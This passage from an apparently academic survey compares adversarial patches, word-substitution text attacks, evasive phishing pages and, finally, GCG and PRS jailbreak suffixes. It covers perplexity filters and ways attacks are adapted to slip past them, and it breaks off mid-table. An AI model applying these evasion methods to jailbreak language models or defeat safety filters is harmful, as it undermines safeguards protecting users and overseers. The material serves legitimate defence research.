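Tarchoun and colleagues count a patch as found if the area Jedi marks and the patch's true area overlap by more than half (the shared area divided by the total area the two cover). On two collections of everyday photographs and one of people walking indoors, Jedi found 87%, 91% and 93% of patches. An older method, Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), which looks for edges (abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels), found between 34% and 57%. But a detector based on edges can also work well. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) built one and reported an overlap of over 88% on pictures with patches.

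The ranking reversed for natural-looking patches. In outdoor photographs of pedestrians, Jedi found only 39% of these patches, while LGS found 73%. The paper still calls Jedi robust to them because it restored up to 76% of the detections they had suppressed. Both results can be true because painting over part of a patch may be enough to disable it. For an alarm like the one in *SpaNN*, the restored detections matter more than the overlap. The scenery may also partly explain Jedi's low detection rate, because streets and trees have high entropy themselves. On the same collection, Jedi recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to a conspicuous patch.

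An attacker who knows about Jedi can limit the patch's entropy. When Tarchoun and colleagues did this, the patches partly escaped detection, but their success rate against the classifier fell from 64% to 8%. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences and reached a similar conclusion about Jedi, but found LGS easier to evade because an attacker can add a penalty for rough texture to the objective.

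Low entropy is a different aim from a natural appearance, though. A photograph of a shaggy dog has high entropy but looks ordinary on a shirt.

### Patches from a generative model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns a list of random numbers z into a picture G(z) that resembles the photographs in its training data. Earlier attackers had mostly adjusted the pixels of a patch directly. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, adjust z instead, to minimise

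detection score of people wearing G(z) + 0.1 × roughness of G(z)

Every candidate patch is then an image the GAN can generate, such as a dog. The GAN's images stop looking real when the numbers in z get too large, so the attack keeps each number between −τ and τ. A larger τ lets the search cover more images but makes the patch less realistic.

Hu and colleagues attacked object detectors, which draw a box around each person in a picture. They scored the detectors by average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right. They counted each detector's results without a patch as 100, so a lower score means a stronger attack.

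| Object detector | Plain white patch | Natural-looking patch trained on this detector | Unrestricted patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 69.6 | 12.1 | 2.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 74.9 | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| YOLOv3tiny | 66.5 | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 72.5 | 22.6 | 12.9 |
| YOLOv4tiny | 59.7 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.4 | 42.5 | 39.4 |

The white patch shows how much of a patch's effect comes just from covering part of a person. The unrestricted patch, made with a method by Simen Thys and colleagues, was the same in every row, yet it was more effective than the natural-looking patches that Hu and colleagues had trained separately for each detector. The comparison therefore probably understates how much effectiveness a patch loses by looking natural.

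Hu and colleagues consider this trade-off inevitable. Object detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore most natural variation, so a patch that resembles ordinary pictures has fewer weaknesses to exploit. They also had ten people rank five patches, made with different limits on z, by how natural they looked. The detector's score fell as the patches looked less natural.

Physical conditions weaken natural-looking patches further. When Hu and colleagues rotated, shifted, creased, blurred and partly covered one, YOLOv4tiny scored 60, even though they had trained the patch under the same disturbances. That made it no more effective than the white patch was without disturbances. They suspect that the GAN may be too limited to produce an image that works under all of them. Smaller patches are also less effective. In another test, reducing the patch from 20% to 10% of the box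 around a person raised the score from 17 to 75.

The attack nevertheless worked on a printed T-shirt. With the wearer about two metres from the camera, YOLOv4tiny detected them 24% of the time in a laboratory and 43% on grass, while it always detected a companion in an ordinary shirt. *Supplemental Materials for Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (2021) reports a further outdoor test in which the detection rate was 51% when the wearer faced the camera and 82% when they turned. The supplement also shows that the score of 8.7 against YOLOv4tiny was favourable, since three patches from different random starting points averaged 15.0.

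*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step. The paper claims that its patches are more varied and less conspicuous.

### Natural-looking patches against defended detectors

Zheng and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, covering 13 attacks, 11 object detectors and 94,000 pictures. The table gives average precision for five kinds of patch, without a defence and with three of the defences. Of these three, SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained to find patches, while NutNet uses a generative model to find areas that do not fit clean pictures.

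| Patch | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys's method, conspicuous | 33.9 | 52.4 | 74.4 | 72.3 |
| T-SEA, conspicuous | 36.6 | 48.8 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| TC-EGA, conspicuous | 44.4 | 58.8 | 68.2 | 80.2 |
| Hu's method, from a GAN | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 80.5 |
| *Diffusion to Confusion* | 71.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 81.3 |

Making patches look natural weakened them far more in this benchmark than in Hu and colleagues' own tests. The benchmark used different pictures, more detectors and a uniform way of placing patches, and it is hard to say how much each difference contributed. Its scores are closer to Hu and colleagues' result with all their disturbances applied together than to their headline result.

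SAC hardly improved the score against the natural-looking patches because it almost never located them. But those patches did so little harm without a defence that the conspicuous ones remained more damaging even with SAC running. The same was true of five of the six defences for which Zheng and colleagues report this comparison. The exception was NAPGuard, against which the diffusion patch did slightly more harm than two of the conspicuous ones. So an attacker who only has to suppress detections, with no person watching and no penalty for setting off an alarm, would usually do better with a conspicuous patch.

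Looking natural helps the attacker more when the operator wants an alarm. NAPGuard's overlap score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 49 to 77 for the conspicuous patches and only 11 and 35 for the natural-looking ones. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine, high-frequency texture between the two kinds of patch, although researchers had often explained such results by a lack of it in natural-looking patches. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the conspicuous patches resembled one another but not the natural-looking ones. A network trained mainly on conspicuous patches therefore had few training examples that resembled natural-looking ones.

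Retraining NAPGuard on the benchmark's more varied patches partly fixed this, raising its score from 79 to 85 against Hu's method and from 71 to 86 against the diffusion patches. The training data included patches from both methods, so the gain may be smaller against an attacker with a new generator.

Making patches look natural is still difficult in more recent attacks. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) penalises fine-grained noise and tries to blend the patch with clothing. It reports high success rates on several mainstream detectors but lists limited naturalness as a weakness. The newest detector in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark was YOLOv7, published in 2023, so the size of the trade-off on current detectors is less certain.

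### How natural the attacks look to people

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys, each asking 24 people to vote for the pictures that looked natural. In the examples they print, two of their patches got votes from 67% and 75% of people, compared with 8% and 50% for two patches made by earlier methods. A real photograph of a dog got 100% in the second survey, while one of their patches got 63%. People judged each patch as a picture on its own, so even a patch that looked natural to them could look out of place on the side of a car.

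Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks*, had people judge attacks in context. They had surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks and found that 20 claimed their attacks looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of those gave no experimental support. For their Physical Attack Naturalness dataset, they used a driving simulator to make 2,688 pictures of vehicles, some clean, some with harmless paintings and some with one of five published attacks. Each of 126 participants viewed 320 pictures for 2.5 seconds each and rated their naturalness from 1 to 5.

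Clean vehicles averaged 3.93 for naturalness, and the most natural attack averaged 2.77. Viewing conditions improved ratings by up to 35%. Attacks looked more natural from farther away, in brighter light and from certain angles, while the background had no significant effect. The choice of picture mattered less, as replacing the image an attack imitated with a cat, the most natural image tested, raised ratings by 5% to 8%. Viewing conditions could also change which of two attacks looked more natural, so researchers who rate their patch from one viewpoint can reach the wrong conclusion.

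Distance and bright light may not help the attacker much. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with printed patches, the undefended detector's average precision rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres, and the patches became less effective as the light got brighter. Those tests used pedestrians instead of vehicles, but they suggest that a patch often works worst in the conditions where people are least likely to find it odd.

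Li and colleagues also tracked where participants looked. Ratings were lower when people's gaze was more concentrated or rested more on the vehicle. A network trained on the ratings and gaze data predicted ratings of other simulator pictures fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. On 504 real photographs, the correlation fell to 0.43, so software is not yet a good substitute for human judges.

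Writing on an object can outweigh the rest of its appearance. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) showed 121 people pictures of objects meant to fool only the machine, to check whether people also took them for real signs. When an object from one earlier attack included the word "STOP", 68% of people took it for a stop sign.

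All of these raters looked at pictures at a researcher's request. None of the three studies recorded whether people near a working camera noticed an attack or reported it. Passersby are not looking for anything odd, so the ratings may overstate how often people would notice. But a guard may have much longer than 2.5 seconds to look. A person who notices a strange shirt would still have to guess that it has something to do with the camera.

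## What human readers notice in altered text and phishing pages

Swapping even one word in a text makes a visible change, whereas every pixel in a photograph can change without anyone noticing. Readers who never saw the original text may still suspect nothing, so studies often measure whether altered text looks wrong on its own. Attackers usually need to fool such readers after getting past an automatic filter. A fake review has to convince customers, and a phishing page has to persuade its visitor to type in a password.

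### How word substitution leaves traces

Many published attacks on text classifiers swap words for near-synonyms. TextFooler, which Di Jin and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from a text x that the classifier labels correctly. It searches for a version x′ that gets a different label, under two constraints:

sim(w, w′) ≥ a for every word w replaced by w′, and sim(x, x′) ≥ b

Here sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, u·v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The vectors come from separate models that place words or sentences with similar meanings close together. TextFooler ranks the words by how strongly they influence the classifier's score, then goes down the list, trying permitted neighbours that lower the score for the correct label, until the label changes.

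A word's vector mixes all its senses, so the replacement may fit the wrong one. *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives the example of a customer review about cables imported from the US and China, in which "china" became "porcelain". In another review, "bill" became "lois", the French word for laws. The replacement can also be ungrammatical, because "compare" and "compares" have similar vectors. For *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues ran a grammar checker on 3,115 altered texts and counted 328 errors of the type "can't compares", compared with 25 in the originals. People rarely make such mistakes, so an automatic check could look for them as well.

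The search makes the traces worse because it picks whichever permitted word moves the classifier's score most, and that word often means something else. In one film review from the same paper, "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic" became "sappy". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the new label.

Tonni and colleagues had people compare 1,800 customer reviews with versions altered by TextFooler and score each pair from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). About a third of the altered reviews contained a word form that didn't fit, 100 contained a changed name, and 22 contained a foreign word. Only changed names had a significant effect, with an average score of 3.12 compared with 2.82 overall. The three kinds of change together explained less than 1% of the variation in scores, so readers were mostly objecting to other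 differences. Even so, the researchers report that people preferred the results when the attack had to avoid all three.

### Thresholds set by human judges

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes made by two attacks preserved a text's meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree" and 5 means "strongly agree". TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, and those of an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. The researchers then looked for thresholds that would raise the average to 4.

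Researchers showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. Based on the answers, they set the minimum word similarity at 0.9, compared with 0.5 in TextFooler. For whole texts, they generated altered versions at five similarity thresholds between 0.95 and 0.99 and collected ten judgments on each of 100 texts per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. The attack with these stricter thresholds also rejected any swap that introduced an error the grammar checker could detect.

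The table shows the attack success rate, in per cent, against BERT, a widely used language model that the researchers trained for each task. In the first three datasets, the model labels reviews as positive or negative. In the other two, it judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Collection | TextFooler's own thresholds | Strict thresholds | Strict, without the grammar check | Strict, without the word threshold |
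|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 87.1 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 74.6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 52.9 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 69.8 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 82.7 |

The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points, a loss of 84% to 94% of the successes. Dropping the grammar check raised the rate by less than two points, so the word threshold mattered far more. An attacker can therefore keep the grammar correct with little loss of success, but most attacks fail when they also have to keep the meaning.

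A more extensive search raised the success rate only slightly. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, the genetic algorithm succeeded 12.0% of the time under the strict thresholds, compared with 10.6% for TextFooler's simpler search, but it needed about 4,400 queries per text instead of 27.

These figures probably overstate how much the strict thresholds hinder a patient attacker. Similarity scores only approximate human judgment, and thresholds this strict presumably reject many rewrites that readers would accept. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people altered the texts by hand and still succeeded 49% of the time when they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the human result suggests that automatic synonym searches miss some natural-looking attacks.

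Morris and colleagues also mixed original and altered film reviews and asked people which ones a computer had changed. People suspected 57% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the originals, so their answers were 69.2% accurate. Later papers sometimes misquote the 69.2% as the share of altered reviews that people suspected. With the strict thresholds, accuracy fell to 58.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

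### How often readers suspect altered text

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger test, with 378 participants, more than 3,000 texts and nine word-based attacks. Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews, one at a time, and marked each as written by a human or altered by a computer. Participants marked 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals as altered. The rate for altered texts ranged from 46.5% to 68.5%, depending on the attack. The 39-point gap between altered and original texts is almost the same as the 38 points that Morris and colleagues found with one attack.

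Readers were worse at finding the altered words, identifying 45% of them in the texts they suspected. When Dyrmishi and colleagues told them how many words had changed and asked them to pick exactly that many, 52% of the picks were right.

Many attacks also failed to preserve the text's message. Participants gave the intended label to 89% of the original reviews but only 72% of the altered ones. For two of the nine attacks, the figure was 55%, little better than chance.

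Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is close to the rate for originals. An attacker who can keep the text clear would therefore raise little extra suspicion among readers like these.

Grammar errors may have made readers more suspicious of altered texts, although Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that they did not. Their questionnaire asked whether a text respected the rules of grammar. Readers suspected 44.6% of the altered texts listed under "yes" and 73.0% of those listed under "no". In their conclusion, Dyrmishi and colleagues treat "yes" as meaning that the text had errors. If it instead meant that the text respected the rules, as the wording of the question suggests, then readers were more suspicious of ungrammatical texts. Such a mix-up would also explain why readers apparently found fewer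 errors in texts with more altered words. It would also explain why the attack with the fewest reported errors when readers saw its texts alone had the most when they could compare them with the originals.

Conditions in both experiments favoured the readers. They knew that a computer had altered some of the texts, they had no other task, and half of the texts were altered. On a real website, the share of altered texts would be much lower. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reviews are altered and that a moderator performs as well as Dyrmishi's participants. The moderator would suspect about 60 of the altered reviews and about 2,100 of the ordinary ones, so only about one in 36 of the suspected reviews would be altered.

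### Optimising against the reader

Readers can also find a text more or less suspicious. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, compare two altered versions of the same film review. One is missing a letter, which a reader could take for a typing mistake. In the other, "american teen comedies" has become "usa childish comedies". A yes-or-no question can hide this difference, although the split in votes shows some of it. In Morris and colleagues' data, one altered sentence got six votes out of ten for "computer-altered", while its original got none. In another pair, both versions got five.

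Tonni and colleagues had people rate how suspicious texts from four attacks looked, on a scale from 1 to 5, and trained a model to predict the ratings. They then built the model into an attack so that the search avoided words likely to alarm a reader. In a small experiment, the resulting texts looked less suspicious. With this method, an attacker can minimise predicted human suspicion without asking anyone, just as they can minimise a monitor's score. But the model learns from ratings of particular attacks, so a program that optimises against it may find texts that it rates as harmless but people find suspicious.

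All of these attacks alter words or letters one at a time. A language model can rewrite a whole sentence in correct grammar, and in 2020 Morris and colleagues already expected better paraphrasing models to allow attacks that go beyond swapping synonyms. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports how suspicious people found phishing emails that a language model had tailored to individuals using their public social media posts. Participants gave these emails an average suspiciousness rating of 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, and rated the harmless emails mixed in with them 0.36 points more suspicious. Another group saw real phishing emails from a collection by the Anti-Phishing Working Group and rated them 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones.

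By these ratings, natural wording is now easy to produce for someone writing from scratch. It doesn't guarantee that a particular message will get past a particular classifier, because a fluent text can still contain the signs the classifier has learned to recognise. A language model can easily produce hundreds of paraphrases, but the attacker still has to submit them until one gets through. Fluent text can also be out of place. Fanchao Qi and colleagues built an attack that rewrites texts in other styles, including biblical English. Tonni and colleagues left such attacks out of their study partly because a biblical product review would not suit a review site.

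### Changes that no reader can see

Even a careful reader cannot see some changes that alter a classifier's input. The Unicode standard, which assigns a number to every character a computer can display, includes characters that take up no space on the screen and letters from different alphabets that look identical, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". If an attacker inserts or swaps in such characters, a reader sees the usual word, but the classifier receives an unfamiliar sequence and splits it into different tokens.

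A program can expose the change by copying the text, deleting invisible characters from the copy, converting its look-alike letters to a single form, and comparing it with the original. Any differences show where the changes are. This works however the attacker chose the positions, because the comparison doesn't depend on the classifier.

But using it as an alarm would produce false positives. Persian and several Indian languages use zero-width characters in ordinary spelling, some emoji contain them, and people who write in two languages may mix alphabets. An operator can avoid accusing these users by passing the normalised copy to the classifier without raising an alarm. This stops the attack from working and leaves the user's own text unchanged.

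Ordinary misspellings fall between the two cases. Dyrmishi and colleagues left them out of their study because readers notice them easily and a spelling checker can often undo them. Neither a spelling checker nor a normalised copy helps against "porcelain" in place of "china", since it is a correctly spelled English word made of ordinary letters. A reader who understands the sentence will object to it, and so might a perplexity filter. Human review and normalisation each catch attacks that the other misses, so a website can't rely on either one alone.

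### When the victim is the reviewer

A phishing page that gets past the automatic detector still fails if its targets notice that it looks wrong. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed people evasive pages, but no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) added that comparison in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*

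The researchers trained their own detector, which caught 98% of phishing pages with 4% false positives. They then made phishing pages that evaded it by adding a row of small images at the bottom, inserting typos, making the typed password visible, or changing the background picture. They also used real pages that had caused trouble for a commercial detector. In two studies with 235 people each, every participant judged 15 screenshots of login and other pages that carried well-known brands. One group saw legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages, while the other saw legitimate pages and evasive phishing pages.

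The first group recognised only 51% of the ordinary phishing pages. The second recognised 62% of the evasive ones on average. They recognised 85% of the pages with typos, but 50% to 56% of the pages with any of the other three changes, which is not statistically different from the rate for ordinary phishing. They recognised 63% of the real evasive pages. Both groups also mistook 12% to 14% of legitimate pages for phishing.

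The size of a visual change had little to do with whether people noticed it. Yuan and colleagues asked participants what had influenced their judgment. Among answers that mentioned a part of the page or an impression of it, 74% of those about pages with typos mentioned the typos, while about 4% of those about pages with a new background, the largest visual change of the four, mentioned the background. One participant took a security company's badge, one of the added images, as a sign that the page was genuine. People who often visited a brand's website did slightly worse on pages imitating it, possibly because they were overconfident.

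An ordinary phishing page gets past this detector 2% of the time and then fools 49% of visitors, so about 1% of attempts succeed. A page with typos fools only 15% of visitors, but it would succeed about 15 times as often as an ordinary page if it always passed the detector. It would still do better if at least 7% of such pages passed. These estimates assume that the ordinary pages the detector misses are about as convincing as the rest. Changing the background would work better still, because visitors find the altered page almost as convincing as the original.

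Participants knew the study was about phishing, and about half the pages they saw were phishing, so people who come across a phishing page unexpectedly would probably do worse. But participants also had fewer clues, because they couldn't see web addresses or click on anything. The figure for real evasive pages is harder to interpret because those pages were not altered versions of the ordinary ones, which came from a collection published in 2018. People may have recognised the evasive pages more often because of flaws unrelated to evasion.

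### What real phishers do

The real pages came from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether attackers outside the laboratory use the methods that researchers study. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to an input most affects the model's output, and most white-box attacks rely on it. The team first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident they could trace to gradients or to the kind of adversarial inputs that researchers study.

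They then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning to compare the appearance of web pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review by hand. The vast majority resembled nothing in the training data. An oddness test might have flagged many of these pages, but it might also have flagged the newly redesigned websites of legitimate companies.

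Two researchers examined 100 of the remaining pages and tried to infer how each had confused the detector. Yuan and colleagues report that 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 had a blurry logo, 20 used cropping, and 16 left out the name. Another 13 had no visible logo, 11 stretched the logo, and 8 added a background pattern. Some pages used more than one trick. Apruzzese and colleagues note that phishers have known such techniques for decades. Anyone with an image editor can apply them without knowledge of the model.

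A 2021 contest supports the idea that expertise can replace computation. Participants had to get phishing pages past detectors that they could only query, using as few queries as possible. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, four teams achieved the maximum score, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The organisers' testers, who knew something about the system, had needed about 5,000. One participant made more than 110,000 queries and scored 3 points out of 70. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the first and third teams had relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winning team was the last of the leading four to submit, so keeping its query count low may have taken a lot of working time.

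Researchers rarely measure the human effort that an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort. In a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint, Konstantin Berlin, who led AI work at the security company Sophos, wrote that the main expense for a criminal business is building a tool that produces varied attacks without an obvious common mark, rather than optimising an adversarial input. Pages that look natural individually can still become detectable if thousands of them share a template.

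This is good evidence that many phishers succeed without optimisation, but only weak evidence that none of them optimise. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)", and nobody can confirm an attacker's method from a finished page. Their sample could also have missed the best attacks, because it consisted of pages that the detector classified with low confidence. The detector would have confidently classified a well-optimised page as harmless, so the experts would never have seen it. The sample also predates the public release of ChatGPT by a few months, so it provides little evidence about what phishers can automate today.

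Researchers in other fields still rely on the same evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with network intrusion detectors, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of any confirmed gradient-based attack. It adds that such attacks should be rare there because outsiders can't see the model's internals or query the system. Neither obstacle applies to openly available language models, which attackers can download and use to compute as many gradients as they like.

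## Optimised prompts and perplexity filters

In July 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models in this way to attack chatbots. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens, called the suffix, to a forbidden request. A program searches for the suffix that makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing, because a model that does so often goes on to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Tokens can't be changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which swaps might help. The program therefore tries many swaps, keeps the best and repeats.

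This search takes a lot of computation. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) allowed the attack 513,000 model evaluations and estimated that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Adding a 20-token suffix raised the share of harmful requests that the open model Vicuna complied with from 5% to 79%, and raised Guanaco's from 31% to 96%. An attacker can also compute a suffix on an open model and then use it on a closed one such as ChatGPT.

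The suffixes look like scraps of code, punctuation and several languages run together. A filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was therefore an obvious defence.

### The first perplexity filters

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 attack prompts with GCG and scored them with GPT-2, a small older model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all were above 200, excluding prompts that still contained the search's placeholder text. These scores cover the request as well as the suffix, so the suffixes alone must have far higher perplexity. For example, if a 15-token request has a perplexity of 30 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 20,000, the whole prompt scores only about 1,200.

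The researchers compared the attacks with about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Most ordinary English scored low, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. The high scores came from single words and short phrases, especially ones with code, formulas, misspellings or foreign words. Any threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also have rejected some of these harmless prompts.

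Length helped to separate attacks from harmless prompts with extreme perplexity scores, because an attack contains a full request plus a suffix, while many of those harmless prompts were very short. A classifier trained on perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks in the test set. It missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks, which read like ordinary text.

Jain and colleagues tested two filters on five open models, using each model's own probabilities to score the prompts. One filter scored the whole prompt. The other split it into windows of ten tokens and used the highest window score. They set each threshold at the highest score of any harmful request without an attack string in their collection, so all of those requests passed. No attack passed either filter on four of the models, and on the fifth, 1% passed the whole-prompt filter.

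Averaged over the five models, the whole-prompt filter also rejected 6.3% of harmless instructions and the windowed filter rejected 8.9%, with the windowed rate ranging from 2.5% to 16% across models. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one harmless prompt in ten, and suggested sending flagged prompts to a second defence instead, such as having another model paraphrase them. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as for bare requests, but reduced the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10% to 15%. A harmless prompt flagged by mistake would then get a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal.

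### A fluency term that ruined the attack

To imitate an adaptive attacker, Jain and colleagues changed the objective to

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × log-perplexity

and tried several values of the weight α. At α = 0.1, the attack nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% of attempts passed the windowed one. Any larger weight that they tried made the suffix useless, so the attack fell apart before it could pass the windowed filter reliably.

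Shorter suffixes did better. At the same weight, 10-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time without a filter, and 32% of them passed the windowed filter. If passing the filter and succeeding were independent, about 17% of attempts would do both. But the bare requests, which pass the filter by design, already succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna and 31% on Guanaco, so the attacker may have gained little by adding a suffix.

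Carlini and Wagner had evaded every image detector they attacked with full knowledge of how it worked, and Jain and colleagues expected an image optimiser to satisfy a combined objective like this one quickly. They concluded that text was harder to attack adaptively than images, because discrete tokens leave less room to satisfy two goals at once. They also blamed the weakness of existing text optimisers, and warned that this weakness might not last.

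### The word-pair filter and stronger attacks

Two years later, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, reached a different conclusion with stronger attacks. Their filter does not use a neural network at all. It counts how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, forum posts and code, and estimates the probability that token w follows token v as

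P(w | v) = (number of times w follows v) / (number of times v occurs)

with a small correction so that pairs missing from the collection do not get a probability of zero. The filter then slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt and calculates the perplexity of the seven pairs inside it:

score = [ 1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇) ]^(1/7)

The filter rejects a prompt if any window scores 38,276 or more. The researchers chose this threshold so that 99.9% of windows from ordinary text would pass, and about the same share of a separate set of user-style instructions also passed. The scores are much higher than a language model's because each estimate uses only one preceding token.

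The threshold is lenient. Suppose an ordinary pair has a probability of 1 in 1,000. A pair that never occurs in the collection would have a probability of about 1 in 31 million if its first token is of average frequency. A window with two unseen pairs would score about 19,000 and pass, while one with three would score about 84,000 and fail.

A simple count is practical for research because the score doesn't depend on which model is under attack, anyone can see which pairs made it high, and checking a prompt takes only a table lookup. Counting longer sequences made the filter worse, because many harmless ones never occur even in a trillion tokens.

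Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. They adapted each attack so that its search discarded candidates that failed the filter. This imposed a fixed limit, instead of the weighted sum that Jain's attacker had to optimise. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

| Attack | How it searches | No filter | Filter, attack not adapted | Filter, attack adapted |
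|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random token swaps in a suffix, inside a fixed template | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| GCG | Token swaps guided by the gradient | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN | Recombines and rewrites text placed before the request | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| BEAST | Builds a suffix from likely continuations | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

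(The paper prints 0.09 as GCG's average under the filter without adaptation, but its figures for the ten models average 0.01.)

The filter almost completely stopped the two strongest existing attacks. But once PRS was adapted, its success fell by only seven points on average. The largest drop was on Llama2-7b, from 0.82 to 0.63.

The filter barely affected the three attacks designed to produce fluent text, but they were weak even without it. The adapted GCG, which starts with gibberish and discards whatever is too odd, beat all of them. This ranking may not hold for newer fluent attacks, since PAIR and AutoDAN depend on a second language model to write their prompts, and in these tests that model was Mixtral, an open model from 2023.

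The adapted suffixes still did not read like ordinary text. Against Llama2-7b, the median word-pair score of PRS suffixes fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold. Llama2-7b's own perplexity for them fell from about 784,000 to 56,000, a level still typical of gibberish. The ordinary text in the collection includes program code and forum posts, and the adapted attacks on most models relied on word pairs from code. An operator whose users paste in code can't simply reject such pairs.

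### Why the two studies disagree

The threshold accounts for part of the difference. Jain's windowed filter rejected about 9% of harmless instructions, while the word-pair filter rejected about 0.1%. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the word-pair filter until only 95% of ordinary text passed, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama2-7b in a test of 50 requests. A strict filter can stop most of these attacks, but Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that users might not accept so many rejections. More than 5% of users could be rejected, because the threshold applies to short windows and a long prompt contains many of them.

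Better attacks account for another part. PRS was far stronger than GCG even without a filter. It also often got past the kind of filter that Jain and colleagues used, which scores windows with the target model itself. On Llama2-7b and the same 50 requests, PRS succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time against either the word-pair filter or the model-based one. All the prompts made for the model-based windowed filter also passed the whole-prompt version. But every threshold in this comparison was set to pass 99.9% of ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show how PRS would do against a model-based filter as strict as Jain's.

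It was therefore too early for Jain's group to doubt that adaptive attacks would work, though they had acknowledged that they might be wrong. Their filter's strength also depended on a false-positive rate that they themselves had called untenable.

### Does a higher computing cost protect anyone?

PRS needed different amounts of computation to beat the two filters. Boreiko and colleagues measured this in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. The last column converts their medians into time, assuming a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is plausible for a data-centre graphics processor.

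| Filter on Llama2-7b | Success | Median operations per request | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 6 minutes |
| Word pairs | 0.62 | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 minutes |
| Model-based, windowed | 0.62 | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes |

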